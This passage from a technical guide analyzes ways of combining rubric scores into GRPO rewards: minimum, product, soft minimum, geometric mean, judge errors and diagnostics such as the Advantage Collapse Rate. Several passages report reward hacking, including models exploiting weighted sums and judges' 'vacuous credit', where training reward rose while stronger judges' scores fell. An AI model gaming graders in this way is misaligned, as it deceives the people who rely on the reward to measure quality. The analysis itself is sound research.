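The comparison also assumes that 0.4 for plain language is worse than 0.5 for fluids, which depends on how strictly the judge marks each criterion. If the judge almost never gives more than 0.5 for plain language, that criterion will usually set the reward, even in responses that are weaker on another criterion. Strict marking affects a weighted sum less, because GRPO subtracts the average, which cancels any reduction that is the same for every response.

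Under a minimum rule, random grading errors bias the reward as well as adding noise. Suppose all five criteria deserve the same score, and the judge adds independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The average of the five marks equals the deserved score in expectation, but their minimum is about $1.16s$ too low on average, because it is the mark with the most negative error. With twenty criteria, the shortfall is about $1.87s$. For five criteria, the minimum also has a larger standard deviation than the average, $0.67s$ compared with $0.45s$.

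The shortfall would cancel out if it were the same for every response in a group, but it differs between responses. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, a balanced response that deserves 0.5 on all five criteria has an expected minimum of 0.38. A lopsided response that deserves 0.45 on one criterion and 0.9 on the others has an expected minimum of 0.45, because errors on the high scores almost never make them the lowest. The lopsided response therefore scores higher on average, even though its true minimum is lower.

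The same effect favors responses that the judge grades consistently. For example, one response might deserve 0.7 on every criterion and be graded with errors of 0.1, while another deserves only 0.65 but is so formulaic that the errors shrink to 0.02. Their expected minimums are 0.58 and 0.63, so training would move the model towards the formulaic response. These figures assume that errors on different criteria are independent. If the judge is lenient or harsh on a response as a whole, its errors are correlated and the shortfall is smaller. The shortfall disappears if all five marks are wrong by the same amount.

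With pass/fail marks, a minimum is especially sensitive to judges that wrongly fail good work. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of the criteria that a response meets, a flawless response to the fever prompt earns 0 about 23% of the time, while an equal-weight sum would lower its score by only 0.05 on average. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared language-model judges on 1,248 human-reviewed citation decisions. Judges with similar F1 scores, a common summary of accuracy, differed substantially in how often they wrongly passed or wrongly failed a citation. For a minimum over many criteria, the rate of wrongful failures is therefore a better guide than overall accuracy. The paper also suggests combining several judges that disagree, which would reduce the errors and the reward lost to them.

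### The minimum compared with the product

The product reflects improvements that the minimum hides. In the opening example it gives the three responses 0.162, 0.018 and 0.0189, so the response with two scores of 0.9 ranks far above the others. Researchers in fuzzy logic, which lets statements be partly true, have studied both rules as versions of "and". *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) states that the product is the only shadow-lifting rule among the fuzzy versions of "and" known as t-norms.

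Van Krieken and colleagues derive the derivatives of these rules. The product's derivative with respect to one score is the product of all the other scores, and the derivative of the product's logarithm is one divided by that score. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to design molecules with several required properties, uses the geometric mean, the $n$th root of the product of $n$ scores.

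| Rule | Derivative for $s_i$ | At (0.2, 0.9, 0.9) | At (0.2, 0.3, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | $1/n$ | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Minimum | 1 for the lowest, otherwise 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Product | $\prod_{j\ne i}s_j$ | 0.81, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.06 |
| Logarithm of the product | $1/s_i$ | 5, 1.1, 1.1 | 5, 3.3, 3.3 |
| Geometric mean | $\frac{1}{n\,s_i}\big(\prod_j s_j\big)^{1/n}$ | 0.91, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.44, 0.29, 0.29 |

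The product's slopes are smallest when several scores are low, which is when the response most needs to improve. Van Krieken and colleagues call this "not a sensible learning strategy". If two scores are zero, every slope is zero. If only one is zero, only that score has a nonzero slope, so improving the others has no effect on the product, as with the minimum. Long rubrics also shrink the slopes. With twenty criteria at 0.8, each has a slope of 0.014. The minimum always has a slope of 1 for the worst score, regardless of the number of criteria or the other scores. The product's logarithm keeps a strong slope at low scores, but both the logarithm and its slope become infinite at zero.

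In GRPO, these slopes matter only as a guide to how far apart the rewards of different responses will be. If every response in a group has a tiny product, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the differences again. But if one response is much better than the rest, the differences among the rest stay small. In the opening example, the product gives advantages of +1.41, −0.71 and −0.70, so the third response's small lead in urgent care has almost no effect.

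In experiments, the product has only a modest advantage over the minimum. Van Krieken and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits with labels for 1% of the images, and used logical rules to learn from the rest. One rule was that two images of the same digit must get the same label. Accuracy was 95.2% with labels alone, 95.3% when the rules were added using minimum-based logic, and 96.5% when they were added using product-based logic with the logarithm. The product-based version also put ten times as much weight on the rules, so its higher accuracy may not come entirely from the choice of logic.

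They attribute the minimum's poor result to exceptions. If the rule is that all ravens are black and someone has painted one raven red, the minimum puts the whole learning signal on that raven. In a rubric, the exception would be a criterion that does not fit the prompt. For example, if a criterion requires asking for the child's age but the parent has already given it, a response that sensibly doesn't ask gets a low mark, and that mark alone determines the reward.

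Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, found even less difference. They trained image classifiers to respect logical constraints and used a formal verifier to check whether the constraints held for all small changes to an image. On pictures of dice, the constraint was to predict exactly one of each pair of opposite faces. The verifier proved that it held for 2.9% of test images after training with the minimum and 3.4% with the product, well within the variation between runs. On a robustness test with handwritten digits, both scored 0%. Flinkow and colleagues caution that their experiments cannot separate the effect of shadow-lifting from the effect of the range of values each logic uses. Training with either rule also differentiates through the loss, so these results are at best indirect evidence about training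 that compares samples.

### The case for the minimum

Shadowing is part of requiring every criterion. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) observes that ordinary logical "and" is not shadow-lifting either, because a conjunction with one false part stays false however true the other part becomes. If a continuous rule always rewards an improvement in the second-worst criterion, that improvement can offset a small enough drop in the worst one. A designer who wants a continuous rule with no such compensation, however slight, therefore has to accept some shadowing.

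The minimum also directs effort to where many designers want it, because a model can earn more only by improving its worst criterion, and then the next worst. For the response with scores (0.2, 0.9, 0.9), raising urgent care to 0.5 adds 0.3 to the minimum but only 0.1 to an equal-weight sum. Perfecting the other two criteria adds 0.07 to the sum and nothing to the minimum. A weighted sum lets high scores on easy criteria make up for a low score on a critical one, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* counts a model that learns to exploit this as hacking its reward.

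Another advantage of the minimum is that duplicate criteria don't affect it. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (2023) compared six differentiable logics and found that only the minimum-based one satisfies all the logical laws it considered, including idempotence, which means that combining a statement with itself changes nothing. By contrast, if a language model writes a rubric that includes the same requirement twice, a sum counts the requirement double and a product squares its score.

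The argument assumes that the model can improve its score on the worst criterion. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) describes a related problem in training on several tasks at once. When the algorithm strictly maximized the reward on the worst task, that task's weight quickly rose towards one and the others got almost none. A criterion on which the model makes no progress could dominate a minimum in the same way, although the paper's result concerns tasks rather than criteria. If the judge gives 0.2 for plain language whatever the response contains, and no other score is lower, every response earns 0.2 and no group provides a learning signal.

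## Finding out why a training run has little signal

A rarely passed gate, a long rubric and a faulty grader can all produce groups in which every response gets the same reward. Each needs a different remedy, so the designer should find the cause before changing the aggregation rule. Most of the evidence is in the criterion scores the judge has already given, provided the training code saves them before combining them.

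### What to log

| Quantity | Fever rubric, all-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|
| Pass rate of each criterion | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 |
| Joint pass rate | 0.030 |
| All-fail and all-pass groups | 78% and almost 0% |
| Distinct rewards per group | 1 in 78% of groups, 2 in the rest |
| Responses that fail exactly one criterion | 27% fail only urgent care, 4% fail only one of the others |

The last row shows which criterion caused a failure. If a response fails three criteria, fixing one still leaves the reward at 0, so the cause is clear only when a response fails exactly one. A second check recomputes the joint pass rate with one criterion left out. Leaving out the urgent care criterion raises the rate from 0.03 to 0.30, while leaving out plain language raises it only to 0.034. Neither check needs new judge calls, but both need a score for every criterion. A gate that stops grading at the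 first failure saves money but doesn't produce all of those scores.

Training libraries log only some of the information needed to find out why a run has little signal. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists the average reward from each reward function and the average standard deviation of rewards within groups. If a rubric is implemented as a single reward function, its criteria are combined into one average, so the designer has to log each criterion separately. verl-omni's *Training Metrics* (2026), written for diffusion models, also lists the share of groups with zero standard deviation and describes a value that stays above 0.5 as a warning sign. According to the same page, the average standard deviation usually declines before that share jumps, so both are worth plotting.

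### Why the usual curves look normal

The printed loss is almost useless for diagnosing weak signal. Advantages in a group add up to zero by construction, so when training makes one update per batch of samples, the reward part of the loss is zero whether or not the group provides any signal. The printed value is then just the penalty for drifting from the reference model. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a reply multiplies a user's final drift of 0.00055 by the default penalty weight of 0.04 and gets 0.000022, almost exactly the loss that had worried the user. The gradients in that run were not zero, so the model was changing. But a nonzero gradient doesn't prove that the model is learning from the rewards, because the drift penalty also has a gradient.

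A textbook chapter from Manning recommends the standard deviation of the advantages as a better guide. GRPO usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards, so the advantages have a standard deviation of 1 in an informative group and 0 in a silent one. Over a whole batch, their standard deviation is therefore the square root of the share of informative groups, or about 0.47 in the running example.

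Accuracy curves can also mislead, because they are noisy when passes are rare. With a joint pass rate of 0.03, a batch of 64 groups of eight contains about 15 passes, and the recorded rate varies between roughly 1.5% and 4.5% by chance. This makes it hard to tell a run that learns slowly from one that learns nothing, and easy to mistake a flat stretch for a model at its limit.

Another option is to count near-zero advantages. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in training an agent to operate phone apps, the share of advantages within 0.01 of zero rose from 0.14 to 0.48. This measure can overstate the problem when rewards have several levels. In the running example's group with weighted sums from 0.4 to 0.8, four of the eight responses score exactly the average and so have zero advantage, even though the group is informative.

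### The Advantage Collapse Rate

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, define a single number for the silent groups, the Advantage Collapse Rate (ACR):

$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}(\sigma_j < \tau).$$

$N$ is the number of groups in the batch, $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in group $j$, and $\tau$ is a threshold, typically $10^{-6}$. The ACR is the share of groups that are not informative, which is 0.78 in the running example. It takes almost no extra computation, since GRPO already computes $\sigma_j$.

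He and colleagues trained six models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on medium-difficulty math problems and measured average ACRs between 0.28 and 0.45. They also ran 245 configurations that varied the model, problem difficulty and group size. The average ACR over the first 100 steps had a correlation of −0.785 with final accuracy and explained 62% of its variance. Final accuracy was about three points lower for each additional 0.1 of early ACR.

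That is useful as an early warning, but as evidence that silent groups cause poor results, it has the same weakness as the correlation that Zhang and colleagues reported. In one of the paper's own experiments, raising the sampling temperature, which makes responses more random, from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the ACR from 0.46 to 0.08, but accuracy peaked at temperatures between 0.3 and 0.5. This suggests that the relationship is not a simple causal one.

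The ACR also counts all-fail and all-pass groups together. In one of the models, 24.8% of groups were all-fail and 15.2% were all-pass. It also counts only exact ties, so a group whose rewards differ by 0.001 is treated as healthy even if the difference is judge noise.

The paper's remedy, Adaptive Virtual Sample Policy Optimization (AVSPO), adds invented reward values that correspond to no text to a silent group before computing its average and standard deviation. In an all-fail group, these values lie between 0 and 0.1, so the real responses fall below the new average. At the running example's ACR, AVSPO would add eight values and give all eight failures the same advantage, −0.81.

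He et al. prove that, on average, this update lowers the total probability of failing. But combining their result with the earlier formula for $\nabla_\theta p$ shows that the average update is proportional to the pass rate, while the noise from sampling eight responses does not shrink as the pass rate falls. At a pass rate of 0.03 the update is mostly noise, and at 0 it has no useful direction.

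In the paper's tests, AVSPO nevertheless lowered the ACR to between 0.11 and 0.18 and raised average accuracy by about 4 to 6 points over GRPO. But restoring signal did not ensure that training helped. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, five of the six models trained with AVSPO scored below their untrained versions, as did all six trained with plain GRPO. The experiments used pass/fail rewards from deterministic checks. He and colleagues leave graded and noisy rewards, the usual kind in rubric training, to future work.

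### Criteria that cancel out

The ACR applies to whole groups, but single criteria can also lose their influence. Under a weighted sum, a response's distance from the group's average is

$$r_i-\bar r=\sum_j w_j\,(s_{ij}-p_j),$$

where $s_{ij}$ is response $i$'s score on criterion $j$ and $p_j$ is the group's pass rate on it. If every response passes a criterion or every response fails it, its term is zero for all of them. In a group where all eight fail urgent care, raising that criterion's weight from 0.2 to 0.9 and leaving the others alone changes no advantage.

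*Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often rubric criteria provide no training signal. The study sampled responses from two untrained models to 1,300 prompts, some with images and some from the medical benchmark HealthBench. Between 17% and 26% of the criteria were "saturated", meaning every sampled response passed them, and 20% to 33% were "dead", meaning every response failed them. Criteria that could not affect the update carried 45% to 51% of the weight. The weights that people had assigned were essentially uncorrelated with how much a criterion's results varied between responses, and about half of the most heavily weighted criteria did not vary at all. A weight expresses how much a criterion matters in the final answer, which can differ from how much it influences training now.

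A criterion that every response fails gives no learning signal. In a sum, the other criteria can still give signal, but a pass/fail minimum, or a gate with that criterion as its condition, removes their signal too.

The method that Tyagi and colleagues propose, POW3R, keeps the weighted sum and moves weight toward criteria that currently vary. After each pass through the data it computes, for every criterion of every prompt, the standard deviation $g_j$ of the verdicts (slightly smoothed) and divides it by the weighted average $\bar g$ for that criterion's category. The target multiplier for the human weight is

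$$\hat\alpha_j=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(0.5+0.5\,\frac{g_j}{\bar g},\;0.67,\;1.5\right).$$

The current multiplier moves a fifth of the way to this target each time. Rescaling then keeps each category's total share of the reward constant.

With 16 responses per prompt and three base models on each of the two datasets, POW3R had the best result in 24 of 30 comparisons. In the one setting that the paper reports in detail, it reached the same scores as the fixed weightings in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. The all-or-nothing reward barely changed any model's scores. One vision model met every required criterion on 14.7% of the image prompts before training, 14.6% after all-or-nothing training, 17.9% with a fixed weighted sum and 20.2% with POW3R. Rewarding only complete success thus produced fewer complete successes than rewarding the criteria separately. On HealthBench, complete success improved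 less reliably, and POW3R was slightly behind a fixed weighting for two of the three models.

POW3R can reduce the weight of a critical criterion that no response passes. In the fever example, suppose that the other four criteria get 7, 6, 6 and 5 passes out of eight while urgent care gets none. If that pattern persists and all five belong to one category, the weight of urgent care drifts down from 0.20 to about 0.13, which lowers the pass margin from −0.6 to −0.74. POW3R also cannot distinguish real variation from an erratic judge. If a judge passes or fails responses on a criterion at random with even odds, its verdicts vary as much as possible, so the criterion gains weight. Tyagi and colleagues report 91% to 94% agreement between their judges and a more careful reference judge, and acknowledge that any consistent bias carries over into the weights.

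### Four causes of a silent run

A training run may have little signal because responses very rarely meet one criterion. That criterion's pass rate is near zero while the rest are moderate or high, and leaving it out multiplies the joint pass rate. The fever rubric is a clear case, since about 86% of the responses that fail exactly one criterion fail the one on urgent care.

*Many moderately hard criteria.* Each criterion's pass rate looks acceptable on its own, but the joint rate is close to zero. With twenty independent criteria, each with a pass rate of 0.8, the joint rate is 0.012, and leaving out any one criterion raises it only to 0.014. The average response fails four criteria and only about 6% of responses fail exactly one, so improving the pass rate on a single criterion would barely help.

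*A grader that fails good answers.* In the log, this can look just like a rubric with many hard criteria. At the 5% rate of wrongful failures used earlier, and with independent errors, a perfect answer to a ten-criterion rubric passes with probability

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60.$$

Grading answers that experts have already approved is the way to tell the difference. About eight of twenty perfect answers would fail, which is easy to notice. Grading the same response twice also helps because random errors change between attempts, but a criterion that the grader consistently misreads will fail both times.

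The damage from these errors depends on the stage of training. If 5% of responses truly meet all ten criteria, the recorded pass rate is 3%, and the share of groups of eight in which every response is recorded as failing rises from 66% to 78%. Once every response meets all ten criteria, the errors cause about 98% of groups to contain both recorded passes and recorded failures. The ACR is then close to 0 and the run looks healthy, but every update rewards responses for escaping random errors.

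If the model has already mastered the criteria, pass rates are near 1 and the silent groups are mostly all-pass. The ACR can be as high as in a failing run, so all-pass and all-fail groups need separate counts. These counts should also be per prompt, since an average can hide a mix of mastered and hopeless prompts. A mastered critical criterion should stay in the rule even though it no longer provides a learning signal, because if it were removed, the model could fail it without losing reward.

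### When the grader passes bad answers

The opposite error does not silence a run. It adds signal, and the signal is wrong. Suppose that 10% of responses truly pass the critical criterion, and that the grader recognizes all of them but also passes 5% of the others. The false share of recorded passes is

$$\frac{0.05\times 0.90}{0.10+0.05\times 0.90}=\frac{0.045}{0.145}\approx 31\%.$$

The share of recorded successes that are false rises as true success becomes rarer. With a judge error rate of 5%, it is 62% at a true pass rate of 3% and 83% at 1%. Even a judge that seems accurate enough would therefore record mostly false successes for a criterion that the model almost never meets.

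Strict rules then give these mistakes a large effect on the update. When only one response in eight passes, its advantage is about +2.65, and the whole positive part of the update depends on that one verdict. A weighted sum reduces the effect of the error. In the running example's group with rewards from 0.4 to 0.8, a false pass on urgent care would raise an average response from 0.6 to 0.8. Its advantage would rise from 0 to about +1.12, and it would share the positive part of the update with two responses that really were better. Under the hard gate, the same false pass would make that response the only one with a reward above 0.

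The ACR falls as the grader gives more false passes. In the running example, the 5% false passes lower the share of silent groups under the gate from 43% to 29%, and the entire drop comes from groups in which every recorded pass is false. A falling ACR is therefore a good sign only if an audit confirms the recorded passes, and auditing them takes little work when passes are rare.

*MetaRubric* suggests that false passes can be much more common than 5%. It uses the term Vacuous Credit for cases where a judge marks a criterion as met although the response lacks the required content. In its example, a criterion requires asking where the patient lives, and the judge passes a response that only says guidelines differ between regions.

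To test this, the researchers took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training, had a stronger model delete everything that met the criterion, and graded them again. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the stronger model deleted only generic statements, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credit, respectively, so the required content did affect the grades, but surprisingly little. The test used only responses that had already earned credit, and the edits left related wording in place, so these figures are not false-pass rates for ordinary responses. The related wording still matters, because a model learns to produce it during training. Designers can run the same deletion test on their own lone passes.

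When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with either judge, the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell. They also found that correcting one false award can change a response's advantage from positive to negative.

*MetaRubric* guards against inflated scores mainly by taking the lowest of three assessments of each criterion, because a response that omits the required content should score zero for coverage whatever the judge thinks of the rest. Removing its evidence checks lowered scores on two benchmarks by 1.22 and 2.59 points, but each configuration was trained only once. The same judge gives all three assessments, so one misreading can still inflate them all. *MetaRubric* also leaves the judge less room to be generous by rewriting vague criteria, such as changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location".

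| Cause | Pattern in the log or audit | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One very rare criterion | Leaving it out raises the joint pass rate sharply | Shaping, or partial credit within that criterion |
| Many moderately hard criteria | Failures spread widely, with no very low pass rate | Soft minimum, partial credit or staged criteria |
| Grader fails good answers | Expert-approved answers fail | Better grader or clearer criteria |
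| Criteria already mastered | Silent groups are mostly all-pass | Harder prompts |
| Grader passes bad answers | Passes survive deletion of the required content | Evidence checks and audits of rare passes |

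## Replacing the minimum with a smooth approximation

When failures are spread over many moderately hard criteria, one remedy is a soft minimum, which keeps the emphasis on the worst score but lets the other scores count a little. It is a smooth function with a sharpness setting $\beta$, and it approaches the minimum as $\beta$ grows. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ that weights the KL penalty in GRPO.) In GRPO, a soft minimum helps because it gives different rewards to responses that tie under the minimum, not because it is smooth.

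### The log-sum-exp formula

The most common soft minimum of $n$ scores is

$$\operatorname{softmin}_\beta(s)=-\frac1\beta\log\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\beta s_i}.$$

The exponentials turn low scores into large numbers, so the lowest score dominates the sum, and the logarithm converts the result back to the scale of the scores. If $m$ is the lowest score, the formula can also be written as

$$\operatorname{softmin}_\beta(s)=m-\frac1\beta\log\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\beta(s_i-m)}.$$

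In this form, the reward is the worst score minus a penalty that grows as the other scores get closer to the worst one. The derivative with respect to each score is its softmax weight:

$$\frac{\partial \operatorname{softmin}_\beta}{\partial s_i}=\frac{e^{-\beta s_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta s_j}}.$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1, so for small changes the soft minimum behaves like a weighted sum that favors the lowest scores. At $\beta=10$, a score 0.1 above the worst has 37% of the worst score's weight, and a score 0.7 above it has 0.1%. If all scores are equal, each has a weight of $1/n$, so improving any of them raises the reward. This makes the log-sum-exp metric shadow-lifting, although Dhonthi and colleagues list it as lacking that property.

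At $\beta=10$, the earlier responses with scores (0.2, 0.9, 0.9), (0.2, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.21, 0.3, 0.3) get rewards of 0.200, 0.145 and 0.150, and their advantages in a GRPO group are +1.41, −0.82 and −0.59. Training now makes the first response, the best all-round, more probable, whereas under the minimum it had the same negative advantage as the second, the worst. The tradeoff is that the third response's lead of 0.01 on urgent care now gives it the highest reward only when $\beta$ is above about 23.

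### A cap on compensation

The penalty is largest when all scores are equal, because every exponential in the second formula is then 1 and the sum is $n$. The soft minimum therefore lies in a narrow band below the minimum:

$$m-\frac{\log n}{\beta}\;\le\;\operatorname{softmin}_\beta(s)\;\le\;m.$$

*Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (Welikala, Lin and Antsaklis, 2023) proves these bounds and a tighter one. If the second-lowest score is $g$ above the lowest, the soft minimum is at most $\frac1\beta\log(1+(n-1)e^{-\beta g})$ below the minimum.

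The width of the band also limits how much the other scores can compensate for the worst one. Suppose the worst score stays at $m$ while all the others rise from $m$. The reward starts at $m-\log(n)/\beta$ and cannot exceed $m$, so it rises by at most $\log(n)/\beta$. With five criteria and $\beta=10$, that limit is 0.161. If the worst score stays at 0.2 and the other four rise from 0.2 to 1, the soft minimum rises from 0.04 to 0.20, while an equal-weight sum would rise by 0.64.

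The cap also shows how large $\beta$ must be for a better worst score to win. Suppose one response has a worst score of $m$ and another has a worst score of $m+d$. The second response earns at least $m+d-\log(n)/\beta$, and the first earns less than $m$. The second therefore wins, whatever the other scores are, if

$$\beta\ge\frac{\log n}{d}.$$

Guaranteeing that a lead of 0.1 is decisive requires a $\beta$ of at least 16.1 with five criteria and 30 with twenty. These are worst-case figures, and a lower $\beta$ is often enough. In the example above, the lead of 0.01 was decisive from a $\beta$ of about 23, although the guarantee for three criteria requires 110.

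Some other smooth minimums allow much more compensation. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) plan routes for self-driving cars and give broken rules negative scores. They point out that a power mean, a type of average, combines a severe violation of −100 and a bare pass of 0.1 into −50, which hides how serious the violation is. The log-sum-exp soft minimum gives −100 for the same pair at $\beta=1$. Halder and colleagues keep the ordinary minimum for combining rules, and note that smooth approximations give up exactness to make the optimization tractable.

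The soft minimum has two small weaknesses. Unlike the minimum, it changes when a rubric includes the same requirement twice, but the duplicate lowers the reward by at most $\log(2)/\beta$, or 0.07 at $\beta=10$. Random grading errors also lower the expected reward, though less than under the minimum. For five criteria that deserve equal scores, with independent errors of standard deviation 0.1, the average shortfall is about 0.04, compared with about 0.12 under the minimum.

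The offset below the minimum matters if the designer compares the reward with a fixed threshold. A soft minimum of at least 0.5 guarantees that no score is below 0.5, but five scores of 0.6 give only 0.44. Adding $\log(n)/\beta$ removes the offset for equal scores but also removes the guarantee. With this correction, increasing $\beta$ from near zero moves the rule continuously from the plain average to the minimum. In GRPO, the offset cancels out if all responses to a prompt have the same number of criteria.

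### Pass/fail scores

If every score is 0 or 1, the soft minimum depends only on the number of failures $k$:

$$\operatorname{softmin}_\beta=-\frac1\beta\log\big(k+(n-k)e^{-\beta}\big).$$

For five criteria and $\beta=10$, the rewards are:

| Criteria failed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.839 | 0.000 | −0.069 | −0.110 | −0.139 | −0.161 |

With pass/fail scores, the soft minimum gives partial credit. Its rewards span a range of exactly 1, and going from one failure to none accounts for 0.839 of it.

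The smooth approximation restores nearly all the missing signal. In the running example, 99.9% of groups of eight are informative, compared with 22% under the all-or-nothing reward. But most of the restored signal is about the easier criteria. In the group where all eight responses fail urgent care and pass 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 of the other criteria, the advantages are +1.57 for the best two, −0.18 for the middle four and −1.21 for the last two. A weighted sum gives almost the same update, with advantages of +1.41, 0 and −1.41. Changing $\beta$ makes little difference in such a group, because it rescales all the failing rewards by the same factor, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation.

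The two rules differ once a response passes every criterion. Suppose one of the best two responses also gets urgent care right. Under the soft minimum, its advantage is +2.63, while the second response, which fails only urgent care, gets −0.14. Under the weighted sum, the second response would get +0.94, so training would reinforce it even though it fails the critical criterion.

The soft minimum treats a critical criterion like any other. A response that passes urgent care and fails the other four criteria earns −0.139, while one that fails only urgent care earns 0. The pass margin is therefore −0.139, slightly worse than the minimum's margin of 0. A designer can correct this by multiplying the critical criterion's exponential by a weight greater than 4, the number of other criteria. With a weight of 8, a response that fails only urgent care earns −0.208, and the margin becomes +0.07.

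The logarithm in the soft minimum is essential. In *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives*, Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020) used an algorithm that needs a reward it can add up over time steps. When a task requires a condition to hold at every step, success is the minimum of $s_t$ over the steps, where $s_t$ is 1 if step $t$ passes and 0 if it fails. They replaced this minimum with $-\sum_t e^{-\beta s_t}$, the soft minimum without the logarithm, and state that this lowers the probability of success by at most $\log(N)/\beta$ for $N$ steps. However, each failed step adds −1 to their sum and each passed step adds $-e^{-\beta}$, so the expected total depends only on the expected number of failed steps, whatever the value of $\beta$.

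Suppose one plan succeeds completely half the time and otherwise fails all ten steps, while another always fails one step. The sum favors the second plan, which never succeeds, so the loss is 0.5 however large $\beta$ is. That contradicts the stated bound for any $\beta$ above 4.6. The bound holds if we apply the logarithm to each attempt before averaging. In a pass/fail rubric, leaving out the logarithm turns the soft minimum back into a count of passed criteria, which is an equal-weight sum.

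### The softmax-weighted mean

Another smooth minimum averages the scores using the softmax weights:

$$M_\beta(s)=\frac{\sum_i s_i e^{-\beta s_i}}{\sum_i e^{-\beta s_i}}.$$

Names for these approximations vary. Welikala and colleagues call this one "soft-min" and the log-sum-exp version "quasi-min", so it helps to check which formula a software library uses.

The weighted mean has no offset, since equal scores give back the same score. Its fault is that raising a good score can lower the reward. Its derivative is

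$$\frac{\partial M_\beta}{\partial s_i}=\frac{e^{-\beta s_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta s_j}}\big[1-\beta(s_i-M_\beta)\big].$$

The first factor is always positive, so the derivative is negative when

$$s_i>M_\beta+\frac1\beta.$$

As a score rises, it adds a larger number to the weighted average but its weight falls, and above a certain point the loss of weight matters more. With two criteria, $\beta=10$ and the worse score fixed at 0.2, raising the other score from 0.2 to 0.33 increases the reward to 0.228. Raising it further to 0.9 reduces the reward to 0.201.

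In the example with three responses, the weighted mean gives 0.201 to (0.2, 0.9, 0.9), 0.242 to (0.2, 0.3, 0.3) and 0.250 to (0.21, 0.3, 0.3). The best all-round response gets the lowest reward, so this rule is worse than the minimum. For scores between 0 and 1, a $\beta$ of 1 or less prevents this reversal, but the rule is then close to a plain average. With pass/fail scores at $\beta=10$, any response with a failure gets a reward below 0.0002, so the rule is practically all-or-nothing.

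### The geometric mean

The geometric mean, $(\prod_i s_i)^{1/n}$, needs no sharpness setting, and when all scores are positive, raising any one of them raises the mean. It ranks responses in the same order as the product, but the root keeps the rewards of long rubrics from shrinking towards zero.

*C-MORAL* describes the geometric mean as a continuous approximation of a minimum, but the approximation is poor with many criteria. If one of five scores is 0.2 and the others rise from 0.2 to 1, the geometric mean rises from 0.2 to 0.72, more than three times the most the soft minimum could rise at $\beta=10$. In the fever example from the beginning, the geometric mean is 0.69 for the polished response that is vague about urgent care and 0.59 for the plain response that is right about it. The soft minimum gives them 0.20 and 0.40, so it ranks the plain response higher, as the minimum does.

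The geometric mean allows this much compensation only when every score is positive. A single zero acts as a gate and makes the whole reward zero, so with pass/fail scores the geometric mean is the same as the all-or-nothing reward. Replacing each 0 with a small floor $\varepsilon$ avoids this, and a response that fails $k$ of $n$ criteria then earns $\varepsilon^{k/n}$. Even a floor of 0.01 gives a lot of partial credit, since a response that fails one of five criteria earns 0.40.

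*C-MORAL* avoids exact zeros by passing each molecular property through an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 at the target value. If the curve's steepness is 5 divided by the required improvement, a property that has not improved at all scores 0.007. If two other properties score near 1, the geometric mean of the three is still about 0.19.

### Limits on any smooth "and"

These faults are connected. Varnai and Dimarogonas worked with signed scores, where zero or more means that a requirement is met, and asked which properties a rule for "and" can have at the same time. They prove that no rule can be

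- sound, meaning that the combined score is zero or more exactly when every requirement is met,
- idempotent, meaning that equal scores combine into the same score, and
- smooth everywhere.

A combined score cannot be both smooth and idempotent if it must be negative when either score is negative and nonnegative when both are positive. If the first score is 0 and the second is positive, the combined score must be 0, because it is negative when the first score is just below 0 and nonnegative when it is just above. Starting from two scores of 0, raising either one alone therefore leaves the combined score at 0. In a smooth function, the effect of a tiny rise in both scores is the sum of the separate effects, which is zero. But idempotence requires the combined score to rise by the same amount as the two scores.

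The minimum is sound and idempotent but not smooth. The softmax-weighted mean is smooth and idempotent but not sound, since at $\beta=10$ it combines scores of −0.01 and 0.1 into +0.02, a positive score even though one requirement fails. Log-sum-exp is smooth but not idempotent, and its offset can make the combined score negative when both requirements are barely met. For GRPO, the lack of idempotence is the least harmful of the three faults, because subtracting the group average removes a constant offset.

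Varnai and Dimarogonas then relaxed smoothness, allowing the slopes to jump where two scores tie for the lowest. They also required the rule to lift shadowing, stay between the lowest and highest scores, and be scale-invariant, so that doubling every score doubles the result. They constructed a rule with all six properties, in which a setting $\nu$ controls how closely the rule follows the minimum. They also showed that the output of any such rule must sometimes fall when a score rises.

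To see why, suppose both scores are −1. If shadowing is lifted, raising the second score must at first raise the result. But the other properties together force the result back to −1 as the second score grows without limit, so the result must fall at some point. At $\nu=3$, the value used in their experiment, the result peaks at about −0.92 when the second score is −0.6. When the second score reaches +1, the result is back to nearly −1, even though the second requirement is now met.

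Scale invariance is the easiest of these properties to give up when training on rubrics, because the judge's scale is known in advance. Log-sum-exp gives it up, since multiplying all scores by 10 has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying $\beta$ by 10, but its value never falls when a score rises.

### Experiments in robot control

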